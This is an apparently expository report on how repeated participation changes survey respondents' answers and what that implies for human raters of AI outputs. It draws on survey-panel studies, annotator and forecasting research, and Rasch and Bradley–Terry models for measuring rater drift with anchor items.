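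In the first test, Amaya and colleagues randomly split the respondents into two groups after all members took a survey about news and media in November 2019. One group of 1,000 got no more questions on the subject until August 2020, while the other 10,855 got invitations to six more surveys about it. In August, both groups and a new cohort of recruits took a survey that repeated some of the original questions.

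In the often-asked group, 50% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of the rarely asked group. Answers about following the news showed a similar pattern. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated questions stimulated interest.

The number of surveys made no significant difference to how often people discussed politics, but panel membership did. Twenty-four percent of new recruits said they discussed politics nearly every day, compared with 18% of rarely asked members. Party identification and voter registration showed no significant differences overall, but among women, new recruits were less likely than rarely asked members to identify with a major party.

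The 57% and 50% come from groups assigned at random, so the seven-point gap is good evidence that the extra surveys had an effect. The comparison with new recruits is weaker evidence. The recruits had joined at a different time and the existing members had chosen to stay, so the comparison depends on statistical weights to make the groups alike.

For the second test, Amaya and colleagues compared cohorts that had joined in different years. If interest grew with tenure, reported interest should have been highest in the oldest cohort and lowest in the newest. In August 2020, however, the newest recruits were the most likely to report following government, at 60%, compared with 55% of the 2014 cohort, 54% of the 2015 and 2017 cohorts, and 51% of the 2018 and 2019 cohorts.

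Amaya and colleagues stress that most such comparisons showed no significant difference. Their counts for government, news and political discussion add up to 18 significant differences out of 102, where chance alone would produce about five. The comparisons overlap, so the excess is hard to interpret, but it does not suggest that tenure and cohort make no difference. Party identification gave the clearest null result, with no significant difference in 20 comparisons.

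These figures don't fit neatly with the experiment. If every extra survey on a topic lowered the answers, members since 2014 should have given lower answers than those who joined in 2018. This may be because recent surveys affect answers more than the lifetime total does.

New cohorts, by contrast, consistently reported lower voter registration than older ones, by about four to seven points. In October 2018, for example, 76% of the 2018 cohort said they were registered, compared with 79% of the 2015 and 2017 cohorts and 82% of the 2014 cohort. Amaya and colleagues conclude that joining the panel prompts some people to register.

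Attrition could explain part of this, because registered voters may be more likely to stay. Only 41% of panelists who joined in 2014 were still active in late 2020, compared with 67% of those who joined in 2018. Amaya and colleagues found that registered voters are more likely to join, and that weighting does not fully correct for this.

The third test used official voting histories, which do not rely on self-reports. In the 2014 election, 68% of the cohort that had just joined voted, compared with 62–64% of the people who would join in later years. The weights make the cohorts comparable but distort the turnout levels, so only the differences are meaningful. The gap had disappeared by the 2016 and 2018 elections, and no later cohort showed one. If joining a panel makes people vote, the effect is brief or rare. Amaya and colleagues included only registered voters in this analysis, so it cannot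 show whether panel membership leads people to register and then vote.

### Are lower reports more honest?

Survey respondents tend to overstate admirable habits such as following the news. Amaya and colleagues think the lower figures reflect more honest answers, because members who have come to trust Pew feel freer to admit that they don't follow the news much. They argue that members are unlikely to be saying "no" to avoid follow-up questions, since a member's answers rarely affect the length of a Pew survey. They acknowledge that fatigue or rushing could also explain the result.

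The experiment's design casts some doubt on this reading. Pew split the members at random, so both groups had belonged to the panel for about the same time on average and should have trusted Pew about equally. They differed in how often Pew had asked them about news. Trust could explain the seven-point gap only if six more surveys had built a good deal more of it.

The rise in reported voter registration is also hard to explain by growing honesty, which should have lowered the figure because registering is an admirable thing to report. Amaya and colleagues attribute the rise to a real change in behaviour and the falls elsewhere to a change in reporting. Both explanations may be true, but they had decided before looking at the answers to treat increases as signs of harmful conditioning and decreases as probable signs of better data. The direction of a change therefore cannot count as evidence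 for that rule.

Another explanation for the seven-point gap seems at least as plausible. People who answer the same kind of question many times may start to apply a stricter meaning of "most of the time", even if their earlier answers were honest. Only comparing their answers with a record of their behaviour, such as a log of what they read and watched, could show which explanation is right. The difference matters for raters because a gradual change in what they count as "good" or "safe" would be drift, including when they answer honestly.

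### Repeated knowledge questions

The 2009 Dutch comparison shows most clearly what kind of repetition has an effect. Toepoel and colleagues asked 981 members of the CentERpanel nine yes-or-no questions. These members answered questionnaires every week and had belonged for almost seven years on average. The same questions went to 2,809 members of a new panel who were taking their first questionnaire. Six of the questions show the pattern.

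| Question | Trained panel, "yes" | Fresh panel, "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know what campylobacter is? | 25.2% | 13.9% |
| Do you know what cross-infection is? | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Do you know what salmonella is? | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Have you heard of Stichting Pensioenkijker? | 39.7% | 22.0% |
| Did you think about your retirement age last year? | 60.5% | 59.1% |
| Will pensions be higher in ten years? | 24.1% | 26.8% |

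Only the differences for campylobacter, cross-infection and the pension foundation were significant. The effect was largest on questions that few people could answer at first, and almost everyone already knew about salmonella.

The number of times a member had answered exactly the same question explained the differences, while length of membership did not. Once Toepoel and colleagues accounted for that number, the gap between the two panels was no longer significant. Their coefficients reproduce the raw percentages when read as log-odds. On that reading, the share of average trained members who had heard of the pension foundation rises from about 17% among those who had never seen the question to about 55% among those who had seen it four times.

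Members were not randomly assigned to see the question four times, so some of this increase may reflect differences between members who never miss a questionnaire and those who do. It is also unclear how much members had learned. Toepoel and colleagues think the question prompted members to look the term up, but nobody asked them to explain what campylobacter is. Some may have said "yes" only because the word looked familiar.

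A two-part study by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, fits the same pattern. *Do They Exist?* (Pineau, Bilgen and colleagues, 2021) compared members of NORC's AmeriSpeak panel who had taken fewer than 20 surveys with those who had taken more, after matching the groups on social characteristics. Experienced members were no better at political knowledge questions, such as which party held most seats in the Senate. The team repeated the survey a year later. *Panel Effects Exists?* (Pineau, Bilgen and colleagues, 2022) found that the 4,916 people who took it both times gave somewhat more accurate answers, or showed more interest, the second time on five of seven knowledge and interest questions.

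Experience with surveys in general therefore made no difference, but seeing the same questions again may have. The second result is only suggestive because the comparison had no group taking the survey for the first time, so a year of political news could also explain the improvement.

General experience did affect how people filled in the form. In the first part of the NORC study, experienced members finished in 10.7 minutes on average, compared with 13.3 for newer ones. They also skipped more questions (1.62% compared with 0.97%), and their answers varied about 10% less. The trained Dutch panel was faster too, taking 436 seconds compared with 576 for the fresh panel. Speed can come from familiarity with the form or from carelessness, and the skipped questions and less varied answers suggest some carelessness. Toepoel, Das and Van Soest, in *Effects of design in web surveys*, also found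 trained respondents more prone to satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. But they found little other evidence that experience changed how people answer.

The second part of the NORC study was more reassuring. The share of questions skipped rose only from 0.63% to 0.88%, and the share of people who chose the first option on at least 70% of questions fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. But this part followed people who were willing to take the same survey twice, who were probably among the more conscientious panelists.

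These results don't justify the confidence of NORC's own summary. *Panel Conditioning* (Bilgen and Dutwin, 2023) concludes that conditioning is "not a major, nor even minor, concern" in panels that serve many clients. Yet in half of the 2021 comparisons of extreme answers, newer members gave more of them, by at least five percentage points. Pineau and colleagues suggest that experienced members may have more nuanced opinions. Experienced members may also choose the middle of the scale because it is convenient. NORC sells access to this panel, which is another reason to look at the individual results as well as the summary.

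The study most relevant to AI rating may be Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel's *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions*, which examined hard questions of preference. It found that novices said "don't know" significantly more often than trained respondents, but found no systematic evidence that training changed the preferences of those who did answer.

### The General Social Survey

Conditioning has appeared in some questions even when interviews were two years apart. In 2006, the General Social Survey, a US survey of social attitudes, began interviewing the same people up to three times, at two-year intervals. Using the 2008 data, Halpern-Manners compared 1,536 people on their second interview with 1,581 on their first. To remove attrition from the comparison, he included only first-timers who took part again in 2010, so both groups consisted of people willing to do at least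 two interviews.

This works only if similar kinds of people dropped out of the two cohorts. Halpern-Manners checked whether age, income, party, health and other characteristics predicted dropping out differently in the two cohorts, and found no significant differences.

He tested 297 questions. About 15 should differ at the 5% significance level by chance, but 35 did. At the 1% level, 21 differed where chance would produce three. After a correction for multiple testing, ten differences remained significant if 5% of the findings are allowed to be false, and 18 if 10% are. In the published version of the study, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) call the evidence "convincing" for at least some items.

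The largest difference was in trust. Among first-timers, 7.9% refused to give information about their telephone, compared with 1.2% of people on their second interview. Refusals to report income fell from 6.1% to 4.3%. The second group also reported slightly more adults in their household (an average of 1.97, compared with 1.87), which Halpern-Manners thinks may reflect greater trust or a better understanding of whom to count.

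These results support part of Pew's explanation, since people evidently become more forthcoming. But people who agree to answer a question about income don't necessarily answer questions about news habits more accurately.

Some opinions differed as well. People on their second interview were more likely to say that government help for Black Americans was about right (53.5% against 43.6%), that racists have a right to speak in public (67.1% against 60.8%), and that sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong (34.9% against 30.8%). No single mechanism explains all three. The answer "about right" could come from reflection or from a habit of choosing the middle, and the survey data can't show which.

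Most of the 297 questions showed no detectable effect, so a panel organiser should not expect widespread changes of opinion after one earlier interview. Shorter gaps between interviews may produce more change. In a separate experiment, Halpern-Manners randomly assigned members of a nationally representative internet panel to different sets of questions and surveyed them again after a month or a year. The effects tended to be strongest when the surveys were close together and when the questions concerned past events that are hard to recall during an interview.

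### Time in sample and the US unemployment rate

The US government's monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, repeats its questions at much shorter intervals. Interviewers contact each household for four consecutive months, stop for eight, and then resume for four more. Each month's sample therefore contains eight groups at different stages, and each group should represent the whole country. If time in the survey made no difference, all eight would show the same unemployment rate, apart from sampling error.

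Krueger, Mas and Niu, in *The evolution of rotation group bias*, found that the measured unemployment rate varies systematically with a group's month in the survey. The rate for groups in their earlier months has risen sharply relative to the rate for groups in later months, and the gap jumped after the survey was redesigned in 1994.

Learned shortcuts could produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 people are working or looking for work, and seven of them are looking, so the unemployment rate is 7%. If one of the seven has learned that saying she is looking for work leads to more questions, and now says she is not looking, statisticians count her as outside the labour force. The rate falls to six out of 99, or 6.1%, although nobody has found a job.

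However, Krueger and colleagues think rising nonresponse probably contributed to the differences, so the differences do not measure conditioning alone. They do show that repeated interviewing can accompany biased answers to a factual question in a professionally run survey. Such bias can also grow, so an organiser cannot measure it once and keep applying the same correction.

### What carries over to AI rating

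Each survey route may have a counterpart in a rater panel. The effects in the last column are inferences from the survey evidence, since nobody has measured them in raters.

| Route | In a survey panel | In a rater panel | Likely effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Opinions become more stable | Raters settle on personal rules for what makes a good answer | More self-consistent, perhaps less representative |
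| Learned facts | Members recognise terms from earlier surveys | Raters recognise reused test items | Test scores overstate accuracy |
| Trust | Fewer refusals | Raters admit more readily that an item confused them | Better, if admitting it costs them nothing |
| Familiarity | Members finish faster | Raters need less time for the instructions | Better, unless they also skim the answers |
| Shortcuts | "No" avoids follow-up questions | Raters prefer the choice that needs no explanation | Systematic error |

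The reassuring results come mostly from panels with varied topics and from questions about respondents' own lives and opinions. A Pew member may answer questions about religion one week and the economy the next. Even the frequently surveyed group in Pew's experiment had only seven surveys about news between November and August, and no one in the Dutch comparison had seen the same knowledge question more than four times before. By contrast, a rater who judges 2,000 pairs of answers in a year answers the same question, "which is better?", every time, often seconds apart, and may depend on the income. None of these studies shows whether the effects of repetition level off after a few rounds or continue to grow.

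Panelists answering questions about themselves can also rely on facts. Retired people can say they are retired however many surveys they have taken, and retirement was one of the questions on which the two Dutch panels agreed. A rater judging whether a condolence letter sounds sincere has no such fact to rely on, so the rater's standard can shift more.

Rater panels have one advantage over survey panels because the material usually changes even though the form of the task repeats. What a rater learns about one answer therefore seldom reveals how to rate the next. Learned facts are a problem mainly for items the organiser shows more than once, including comparisons with trusted answers.

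An earlier example set a pass mark of 62 matches out of 100 such comparisons, which almost no random clicker would reach. If the organiser reuses the comparisons and tells raters afterwards how they did, a clicker who remembers 24 of the answers and guesses the other 76 will match 62 on average, and so will pass about half the time. Long membership gives people more chances to learn the test and to tell each other the answers.

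Bilgen and Dutwin recommend leaving longer gaps between repeated knowledge questions or putting them to different people. An organiser could do this with test items, but it would be much harder with the rating task as a whole, because the job consists of repeating it.

Learned shortcuts may matter even more. Pew could largely dismiss them because its members rarely shorten a survey by choosing one answer over another, but in many rating tasks some answers take less work than others. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs contain a dangerous error, and a rater who reports one has to write a paragraph about it. If experienced raters let a quarter of these errors pass to save time, the measured rate falls to 7.5%. They would probably skip the errors that take longest to explain. Like a shared preference for long answers, this bias would not average out across raters.

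Binswanger and colleagues found that experience did not change respondents' stated preferences, which is the best sign in this literature that long-serving raters could still give ordinary preference judgments. But experienced respondents also said "don't know" less often. That may be harmless when the question is which of two holidays someone would prefer. However, a rater who cannot tell whether a piece of code works should say so, and raters who had lost that habit would give confident labels on exactly the items where scalable oversight depends most on knowing that the human is unsure.

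A developer could measure how much of this happens by copying Pew's experiment. The developer would randomly assign some raters to do little of one type of task for several months, then give all raters the same new items. Pew's uneven split suited a panel of nearly 12,000, but in a small panel it would make shifts harder to detect than an even split would. Suppose how often raters choose the longer answer varies between raters with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With 400 raters, a split of 40 and 360 would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about five points, while an even split would have the same chance of detecting a shift of about three.

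## Whether raters become more skilled with practice

Raters may also improve with practice. A new rater has to keep looking up what counts as "manipulative", for example, while an experienced one knows the categories and has already seen most of the difficult cases. Experienced raters may work faster and notice details that newcomers miss. The organiser also learns who is reliable and can use raters' records to decide whom to keep or promote.

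Practice probably improves accuracy only if raters find out whether their ratings were correct. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* points out that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback and what kind. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and they are particularly well calibrated. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A rater who finds out only whether other raters agreed may just learn to share their preferences.

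### Improvement, departures and learned acceptance

A panel's quality scores may rise over a year because its members improved, because its weaker members left, or because its members learned what their reviewers accept.

Departures alone can raise the average even if nobody improves, as in the earlier example where an organiser dismissed 20 weaker raters.

Raters who learn what a reviewer accepts can become less accurate even as their acceptance rate rises. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 85% of the time, and the reviewer who checks their work does so 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will accept 71% of the rater's choices (68% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). If the rater learns to predict the reviewer's choices perfectly and makes the same ones, their acceptance rate will rise to 100%, but their accuracy will fall to 80%.

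An organiser can remove the effect of departures by comparing the same people's early and late work. Removing the effect of learned acceptance requires correct answers that do not come from the reviewers.

### The 2026 annotator study

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied practice on a difficult, subjective task. They had 25 people label 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. The annotators picked the influence techniques used, such as flattery, from a list of 20, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reactions and the possible consequences. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents.

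Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Five people labelled each text, one from each group, so the repeated sets covered 150 texts.

The average time per text fell 11%, from 6.56 minutes in the first round to 5.86 in the last. People may have been faster partly because they recognised the texts, but they also sped up during the main round, when every text was new.

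Agreement hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference is not significant. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others.

Although the average stayed flat, annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for the typical technique. They often replaced broad labels with more specific ones, which Markiewicz and colleagues take as a sign of finer distinctions. Noise could account for many of the other changes, and the paper cites earlier work in which annotators became less self-consistent over time.

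Experts also listed more consequences per text in the last round, an average of 3.27, up from 2.28, while the others went from 2.45 to 2.51. The experts may well have noticed more, but nobody had established which consequences a complete and correct list would contain.

Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether the later labels were more useful by giving language models first-round or last-round labels as examples and having them label the texts from the main round. The score was the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators named, divided by the number that either named. With 30 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using first-round labels and 0.536 using last-round labels. With three examples, there was almost no difference (0.452 and 0.453). A small Llama model scored 0.268 when trained on first-round labels and 0.275 when trained on last-round labels.

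The later labels did slightly better in all of these tests. A technique counted only if at least three of the five annotators had named it. When Markiewicz and colleagues lowered the threshold to two, the differences were no longer distinguishable from noise.

Another problem with treating these scores as a measure of quality is that the models had to match labels the same 25 people produced in the main round, after a calibration session that followed the first round. If the session changed the group's habits, last-round labels would predict main-round labels better even if the new habits were no more accurate.

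The annotators' ratings of their own competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations, and their confidence rose by 0.39. Yet on a separate workload questionnaire, they found the task more demanding the second time. Markiewicz and colleagues report that the annotators also rated their performance lower, and suggest that they were becoming more aware of their mistakes. There was no answer key, so nobody could check these self-assessments against accuracy.

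The study also had no comparison group that labelled the 150 texts twice without doing the main work in between. The calibration session or familiarity with the texts might therefore explain the changes, though raters leaving cannot, since the same people did both rounds. The evidence for real learning is strongest for the experts, who changed most and also agreed more with each other and with their own earlier labels.

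### An experiment on rules and pay

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had an answer key. They asked 307 people to judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. They randomly assigned each person detailed rules, incomplete rules or a one-sentence standard, which said that wheelchair users must be able to get in without help. Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus for accuracy.

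People with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the standard. The bonus made less difference. People averaged 80.1% with it and 78.2% without it.

People tended to become more accurate and faster as they worked through the images. Each person saw the images in a random order, so the later ones were no easier on average. The results cover only people who finished, so dropouts can't explain the improvement, and the researchers did not accept or reject answers along the way. This is better evidence of learning than the labels in the 2026 study.

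But the improvement came mainly from the barrier-free entrances, which people already found easier. On the other entrances, accuracy over the whole task was only 60% with the standard and 76% with the rules, and practice did little to improve it. An AI system trained on such labels could miss real barriers. People may also have become more willing to answer "barrier-free", which would raise accuracy on the barrier-free images even if they didn't get better at noticing details.

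Laux and colleagues based their answer key on their detailed rules, under which a ramp must have a handrail. Someone who had seen only the standard might reasonably judge that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without one, and would be marked wrong under a rule they had never read. Some of the 11-point gap between the groups therefore reflects who knew the rule. Even so, an organiser with vague instructions would probably gain more by rewriting them than by waiting for raters to gain experience. The task took less than five minutes on average, so the study shows how people settle into a task but not how a year of panel membership would affect them.

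### Months of the same work

The best evidence for much longer periods comes from MTurk. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations from three image-labelling jobs that lasted three to nine months. Accuracy stayed almost level among workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Job | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
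| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers did get faster. The time they took to check a question and its answer fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds at first to less than 3.4 seconds later.

These accuracy figures rest on majority votes by other workers, who could share a bias, but the votes matched the researchers' own verdicts on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items. The votes did not capture everything that matters, however, since about 7% of the people describing images drifted into stock phrases that were correct but fitted almost any picture.

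Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers aim for whatever standard reviewers set. They hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions and hid three test items with known answers in each batch of 58. They randomly assigned workers a minimum score of either 96% or 70% on recent test items, and showed half of each group their current score.

Workers with the 70% requirement averaged 93–94% accuracy, compared with 94–95% for the stricter groups. The difference was not significant, which suggests that people did more than the minimum reviewers demanded. The strict requirement mostly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below 96%. A manager who looked only at the remaining workers would have seen a very accurate team and might have attributed that accuracy to experience.

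The experiment is good evidence against the idea that workers do only the minimum. It is much weaker evidence about learned acceptance in AI rating, because the test items were obvious. One asked whether a picture of a woman in a white dress showed "a very tall sailboat". Workers could answer that without studying a reviewer's taste, but a rater who compares condolence letters for the same reviewer every week has both the chance and the motive to study it.

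Steady accuracy makes selection easier. In the question-writing job, a worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to be average. Five tasks contained 70 question-answer pairs, so an organiser can pick out good workers for simple jobs within hours, without keeping a panel for years.

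### The Good Judgment Project

Identifying good forecasters takes longer, because even an excellent forecast often turns out wrong. The Good Judgment Project was one of five university teams in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and the project scored these forecasts against what happened.

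It used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

B = 2(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not. If the true chance is 80%, that forecast scores 0.32 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.40. The score therefore rewards people for stating the probability they believe, and it does not depend on a reviewer's judgment.

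Each year the Good Judgment Project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If results had been pure luck, about 2% would have kept it.

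Some of the lead was still luck. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in successive years, so someone who is two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists lower correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' ranks in successive seasons, which would imply a larger fall. An organiser who promotes raters on one year's record should expect them to do worse afterwards, even if the choice was sound.

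The superforecasters also worked in better conditions than everyone else. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of the elite teams were more likely to share news and question one another. The project's researchers concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", but the elite teams' better performance cannot show how much selection and development each contributed.

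In another analysis from the project, *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) come closer to isolating the effect of practice. They report that participants did not improve significantly from having taken part in an earlier year. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both had an average Brier score of 0.39. Less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, however, improved Brier scores by 6–12% in each of the four years, compared with a randomly chosen group who had none.

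The veterans had chosen to come back, which might have favored them, but the project had moved its best forecasters into the elite teams, which would have made the remaining veterans look slightly worse. Chang and colleagues found that people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but forecasters chose how often to update, so diligence may explain both the frequent updates and the accuracy.

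This result is a problem for the argument that experience improves skill. Forecasters could see their ranks and their scores, which were based on real events, yet a year of participation alone made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that a forecaster may wait months to learn the outcome. Truthful feedback may be necessary for improvement, but it was evidently not enough here. The project is much better evidence for choosing people on their results, training them and letting them work together than for relying on tenure alone.

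The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions on topics such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and found the two groups equally accurate overall. A rater with a good record in one kind of judgment may therefore not have an advantage over specialists in another.

Superforecasters have nearly lost their lead over AI systems. The same institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. A live contest gave a similar result. Wilson's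 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, not a significant margin. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

### Scoring raters when no event settles the matter

Most AI rating has no equivalent of the missile test, because no later event will show, for example, which of two condolence letters was better. Some tasks have answers that can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests, and an experimenter can tell the judge of an AI debate which side was right. Practice is most likely to improve accuracy on these tasks, but developers have less need for human raters when a computer can check the answers.

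One substitute is to score raters by how close they are to the group's average. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that this works fairly well in forecasting. Forecasters who were closer to the consensus on one set of questions tended to be more accurate on others, with a correlation of about 0.44. Agreement with peers is therefore evidence of skill, at least where the consensus predicts events well.

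In AI rating, an organiser often cannot check whether that condition holds. If 80 of 100 raters favour the longer answer regardless of merit, the consensus will favour it too, and the 20 who judge on merit will get the worst scores. Feedback based on those scores would train the 20 to make the same mistake of favouring longer answers.

The organiser could score some ratings later against what actually happened. If raters judge an AI system's proposed software repair, for example, the organiser can record whether the fault came back and tell the raters months later. A standing panel has an advantage because the people who made the judgments are still on it to learn from the result.

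## Drift in rating standards and how to measure it

Drift is a change over time in the standard a rater applies to the same material. Unlike a gain in skill, it doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. After reading 2,000 chatbot answers, a rater may stop noticing padding or come to hate a phrase that once seemed friendly.

Suppose a panel scores a chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the average rises from 3.6 to 3.9 in six months. The average alone doesn't show whether one busy rater became more lenient, the whole panel did, or the answers improved. Developers can rarely rule out improved answers, because they mostly collect ratings on their newest model's outputs.

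Agreement between raters falls if one person drifts from the others, but it may not fall if the whole panel drifts together. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, and their rate of choosing the longer one rises from 55% to 67%. The chance that two raters picked at random make the same choice would then rise from 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²) to 55.8%. An organiser who tracked only agreement would record this growing bias towards longer answers as an improvement.

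| What changed | Average score | Agreement between raters | Ratings of unchanged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's standard | Moves a little | Usually falls | Change for that rater |
| The whole panel's standard | Moves | Can stay level or rise | Change for most raters, in the same direction |
| The material | Moves | Can go either way | Stay the same |

### Severity in exam marking

Exam researchers have long had to tell strict markers from weak scripts. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which puts the quality of the work and the severity of the rater on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and AI systems that score summaries. For a single criterion, the formula is

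log[P(score c + 1)/P(score c)] = θ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, and τ is the difficulty of getting from score c to the next one up. If the summary has quality 1 and the difficulty is 0, a rater of severity 0 who is choosing between those two scores gives the higher one 73% of the time. A rater of severity 1 gives it 50% of the time.

Software estimates all these quantities together from the scores, but the raters' assignments have to overlap. If one rater marks scripts that nobody else sees, low scores could mean a strict rater or weak scripts.

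This basic version assumes that rater severity never changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses the model in a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) describes several ways to add time to the model.

The simplest version subtracts one more term, β(t), for the average severity of the whole panel in period t. This can reveal shared drift, but if half the raters become stricter and the other half become equally more lenient, β(t) does not change. A more detailed version replaces ρ with ρ(r,t), a separate severity for each rater r in each period. It can reveal both shared drift and drift in individual raters, but its estimates are noisier because each is based on fewer scores.

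Uto's own version reduces the noise by assuming that raters usually change gradually:

ρ(r,t) = ρ(r,t−1) + a random step of typical size σ(r)

The step size σ(r) is close to zero for a steady rater and larger for one who drifts. In simulations where two raters marked each script, this assumption cut the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28, on a scale where raters' starting severities had a standard deviation of 1. Uto cites several studies of real markers in which some stayed stable and others changed gradually, so the assumption is reasonable. It would fit less well if new instructions suddenly changed everyone's severity.

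None of these versions can separate shared drift from a change in the material if every item is new. If all the scripts in a period were half a point better and all the raters were half a point more severe, θ − ρ would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. To separate the two, raters have to mark some of the same scripts in different periods. In Uto's marking experiment, ten raters each marked 134 essays over four days, each in a different random order, so the same essay came up on different days for different raters. A panel that rates each month's outputs in that month has no such overlap unless the organiser creates it.

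Raters can also change in ways that a severity term misses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models two of them. A score may depend on the previous item, as when an average essay looks poor after an excellent one. A rater's discrimination, meaning how sharply their scores separate good work from bad, may also change over a long sequence. For example, a tired rater could give the same average score as before while paying less attention to quality.

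A measured decline in accuracy often leaves it unclear whether raters changed their standards or became worse at the task. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists could have become readier to suspect cancer, or worse at telling healthy cases from cancers. The share of cancers they caught would help distinguish these explanations, since it should rise in the first case and probably fall in the second.

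### Drift in comparisons

Comparisons remove ordinary severity. A strict rater is equally strict with both answers, so severity cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But raters can still change how much weight they give to a feature such as length, confidence or flattery. Adding that weight to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

logit P(a preferred to b) = r(a) − r(b) + w(rater, time) × (x(a) − x(b))

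The logit is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). The scores r(a) and r(b) stand for quality, x measures the feature, and w is the extra weight that a rater gives the feature at a particular time. Splitting w into the panel's average weight and the rater's departure from that average separates shared drift from individual drift.

To detect a change in w, the organiser needs anchor items, which stay the same over time. If raters see only new pairs and choose the longer answer more often this month, this month's longer answers may simply be better.

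Suppose specialists have identified pairs of answers of equal quality in which answer a is 100 words longer than answer b. For these pairs r(a) − r(b) is 0, and if x counts hundreds of words, x(a) − x(b) is 1. The logit of the probability that raters choose the longer answer is then w. In January the panel chooses the longer answer 55% of the time, so w is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In July it does so 67% of the time, so w is log(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71. The panel's weight on length has risen by about 0.51.

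This shift also affects pairs of unequal quality. If one answer were one point better but 100 words shorter than the other, raters would have chosen it 69% of the time in January but only 57% in July. A developer who combined the two months' data would train the reward model on two different standards.

A precise estimate requires many ratings. With 100 anchor ratings in each month, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about −0.07 to 1.08, which includes zero, so the data are consistent with no drift. With 500, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.76. These intervals assume independent ratings and would be wider if a few raters supplied most of the ratings.

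The organiser also has to look at each rater individually. A rise of 12 percentage points in the panel's average could mean that everyone moved by about that much, or that 30 raters in 100 went from 55% to 95% while the other 70 stayed where they were.

If the specialists were wrong and the longer answers were slightly better, the starting figure of 55% may reflect good judgment. The rise to 67% would still come from a change in the raters, since the pairs did not change. Anchors cannot show which standard is better. Raters may have followed a new instruction, or realised that they used to undervalue detail.

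Another problem with anchors that raters score one answer at a time is that the scores may fall as AI systems improve. An answer that earned 4 out of 5 two years ago may earn 3 today because raters have since seen better ones. This is drift by definition, but the developer may want raters to become stricter in this way.

### Hidden repeats

A rater who sees an item again may remember their earlier rating and appear more consistent than they are. Organisers therefore mix repeated items in with new ones and do not announce them.

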